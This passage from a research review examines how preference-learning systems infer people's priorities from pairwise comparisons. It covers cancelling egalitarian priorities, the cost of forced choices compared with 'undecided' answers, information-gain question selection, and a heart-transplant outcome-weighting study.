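Flanigan and Si illustrate this with two people, say Ann and Bob, and two goods. A rule gives each good to one of them. An egalitarian wants each person to get one good. If we ask the egalitarian who should get the first good, the answer depends on who gets the second. If Bob gets the second, Ann should get the first, and if Ann gets the second, Bob should get the first. These two possibilities cancel exactly, so the egalitarian priority has no effect on the answer.

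Suppose the person also slightly prefers Ann, a relative, so that equality has a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1. Because equality cancels out, every answer favours Ann, and the system learns to give her both goods. By the person's own priorities, that rule scores 0.1, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95. No number of such questions would reveal the mistake, and even a system that knew the person valued equality could not learn equality's weight from them.

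The system can misread a priority that doesn't cancel exactly. Suppose someone wants Ann to have 60% of the goods and Bob 40%, and scores a rule by the squared distance from those shares. With two goods, an even split is the best available rule. If Bob gets the second good, giving Ann the first improves the score by 0.70. If Ann gets the second good, giving Bob the first improves it by only 0.30. A person who averages over the two possibilities therefore favours Ann each time, and again the system gives her everything.

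People may sometimes seem to answer inconsistently because they have a coherent view of the whole rule that no set of scores for individual decisions can reproduce.

### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to choose among five candidates, each described by five features. The system chose its questions by information gain and used the noisily rational model. When the simulated person was conflicted or indifferent but had to answer, they used one of three shortcuts: tossing a coin, following the most important priority that favoured either side, or picking the candidate most like themselves.

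The table shows how much the learned rule lost compared with the best choice, as a share of the range between the best and worst choices. The figures are averages over 40 sets of true weights, and the last column covers the single worst decision.

| How the person answered when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
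| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little harm to ordinary decisions, but the learned weights were much less accurate, with errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. This inaccuracy matters if someone uses the weights to describe what the person values, or if the system will face an unusual case.

### How much "I am undecided" helps

The researchers then let the simulated people report that they were undecided, and gave the system a model of when people do this. The comparison below uses a moderate threshold of 0.4 for both indifference and conflict. Weight error is the sum of the differences between the learned and true weights, so its maximum is 2.

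| What the system received | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear choices and reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced choices that fit the assumed model perfectly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Clear choices only, with undecided answers thrown away | 0.34 | 1.8% |

When the simulated person could report indecision, the weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it had not reached that level after 100 questions, even though the choices contained no shortcuts and followed exactly the formula that the system assumed. Forced choices did better only at the highest thresholds, where the simulated person was undecided about almost everything.

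An undecided answer can reveal more about a person's priorities than a forced choice. Suppose two priorities oppose each other at full strength, with weights w and 1 − w. A forced answer without noise shows only whether w is above or below 0.5, which halves the range of possible values. If people are undecided when the weights differ by less than 0.25, "I am undecided" means that w is between 0.375 and 0.625, which is a quarter of the original range.

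It made almost no difference whether people reported conflict and indifference separately or gave one answer for both. The system also learned nearly as fast when it had to infer the thresholds. But it needs to use these reports, because in this comparison discarding them worked less well than forcing people to give a definite answer.

These savings depend on simulated people who report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. In an earlier experiment on kidney allocation, real participants often reported indecision when they had the option. But Flanigan and Si warn that people may overuse this option to avoid the effort of deciding. They also expect smaller gains when the system doesn't choose its own questions.

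### Do easy questions avoid the conflict?

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) made an older proposal, which was to choose questions that people can answer easily. It addressed a flaw in a popular method that picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the preferred one. The method might select a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the method gives its highest score to a question with two identical options, a flaw that MORAL's rule shares.

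Their alternative was information gain, which favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. They also derived a stopping rule, under which the robot asks no more questions once the burden of answering even the best one outweighs the information it provides.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard for preference learning. In the 2019 study, 15 people tried the information-gain method on two simulated tasks, and 12 tried it with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and preferred the resulting behaviour on the two tasks where the researchers asked about it. But participants had ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent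 preferences, so the study did not test people with conflicting preferences.

Whether this criterion avoids questions about conflicts depends on which rewards the system considers possible. Suppose it gives even odds to two candidate rewards for Alice, one that puts toast three points above cake and one that does the reverse. At β = 1, each candidate predicts with 95% confidence that she will choose the food it ranks higher, so asking her gains 0.72 bits. The criterion therefore gives a high score to questions about a conflict between two confident sources. If Alice is torn, though, the system will treat her guess as a reliable answer.

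If we add a third, equally likely candidate that values the two foods the same, the gain falls to 0.48 bits, because Alice might be guessing. If the system became sure that the third candidate was right, the gain would be zero and it would never ask. Not asking makes sense if the aim is to measure a preference. But if Alice's values support incompatible actions and the robot has to act, she still needs to choose between them, and the criterion gives no value to asking her to choose. The stopping rule could then end the conversation with the conflict unsettled.

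An option to report indecision reduces this problem. Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "About Equal" answer, which reduced wrong answers in their simulations. With their formula and settings, adding that answer raises the information gain in the three-candidate example from 0.48 to 0.63 bits. Similarly, the systems in Flanigan and Si's simulations sought a mix of questions that people could and couldn't decide. However, in Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 model, "About Equal" means that the two rewards are close, so the model can't distinguish a serious conflict from indifference.

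### Asking about outcomes in heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues avoid asking which patient deserves a heart. They argue that such questions mix up what people want from an allocation system with how it should achieve it. Instead, they ask people to compare the results of whole systems on six measures:

- years of life gained per donor
- survival on the waiting list after one year
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
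- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- the distance each heart travels

In one comparison, the second option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but also 95 fewer transplants overall and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. People could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

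The method assumes that each person gives every measure a fixed weight. In the first phase, each answer rules out some of the possible weights. In the second phase, the person ranks a random sample from a long list of candidates. The method then removes the candidates that can't be best given that ranking, which often eliminates many without further questions.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study, answering an average of 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). They then answered ten random questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of their answers, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call". These figures rise to 91.2% and 93.6% if predictions also count as correct when the model scored the other option higher by up to 0.1 on its scale, so most of the model's mistakes were on close choices.

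The 80% accuracy is hard to judge because no participant answered the same question twice. If participants were as inconsistent as people were on some of the repeated kidney comparisons, no model could predict more than 82% to 90% of their answers. The study also excluded people who dropped out, on average after about eight questions. Some of them may have found the choices too hard.

Years of life gained had the largest average weight, 0.37, followed by survival on the waiting list, 0.28. The two disadvantaged groups each had a weight of about 0.1. In simulations with real records from 2019, a policy trained on the average weights scored 95% as high as an ideal allocation made with knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for the current US policy. The transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities rose from 58.8% to 66.2%, but the average distance hearts travelled rose from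 610 to 731 miles.

These results show that the optimizer can follow the weights it is given. They don't show that the weights have enough support to guide national policy. The sample was small and academic, and people in it disagreed more than the average weights suggest. The weight on patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about it far more than the rest.

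Comparing outcomes helps with priorities about the whole rule, because a transplant rate for a group summarises many decisions. But fixed weights can't express every such priority. For example, someone who wants two groups to have equal rates doesn't think a higher rate for one group is always better.

### Which remedies help

Letting people say they are undecided has the best support, because it has few drawbacks and avoids forcing a misleading answer. Their reports of indecision also show where a system should withhold a verdict, as Pan and colleagues' rule requires. Someone still has to resolve the conflict by choosing a default or deciding after more thought. Explanations that direct people's attention can make a comparison easier, but they can't establish how much each value should count.

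Asking people the same question more than once can reveal unstable answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used the same six scenarios about who should get a kidney twice in every session. In one, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and has no dependants, while the second would gain 10 years, has two dependants and has waited much longer. If a person's answers differ within a session, that suggests noise or indecision, while a lasting change between sessions suggests that their view has changed.

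However, repeating a question would expose only coin tossing, one of the three shortcuts in Flanigan and Si's simulations. A person who always picks the candidate most like themselves would give the same answer each time, and that shortcut caused the largest losses.

Asking for reasons could reveal priorities that a list of features leaves out, but it has not yet improved predictions. In the heart transplant study, 13 people explained some of their choices. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models each person's explanations and earlier answers. The best result was 79.2% accuracy on the test questions, compared with 82.3% for the fixed weights alone on the same people. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, and the test measured only how well the models predicted answers to similar questions. People may also invent reasons after an intuitive choice, so a system shouldn't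 treat an explanation as a reliable account of why someone made a choice.

Flanigan and Si propose asking about priorities directly. A person would first describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. The system would turn each statement into a formal priority, use comparisons to learn the weights, and ask for reasons along the way to find any priorities it had missed. The person could then inspect and correct the result. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the system could easily mistranslate words into formulas. For example, "Treat the groups fairly" might mean equal shares, equal rates or help for whoever is worst off.

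A correct list of priorities isn't enough if the system asks only about single decisions. In the example with Ann and Bob, the list would include equality, but the system couldn't learn how much the person cares about it. To learn that, it would have to ask about the whole rule, for example whether Ann should get both goods or Ann and Bob should get one each.
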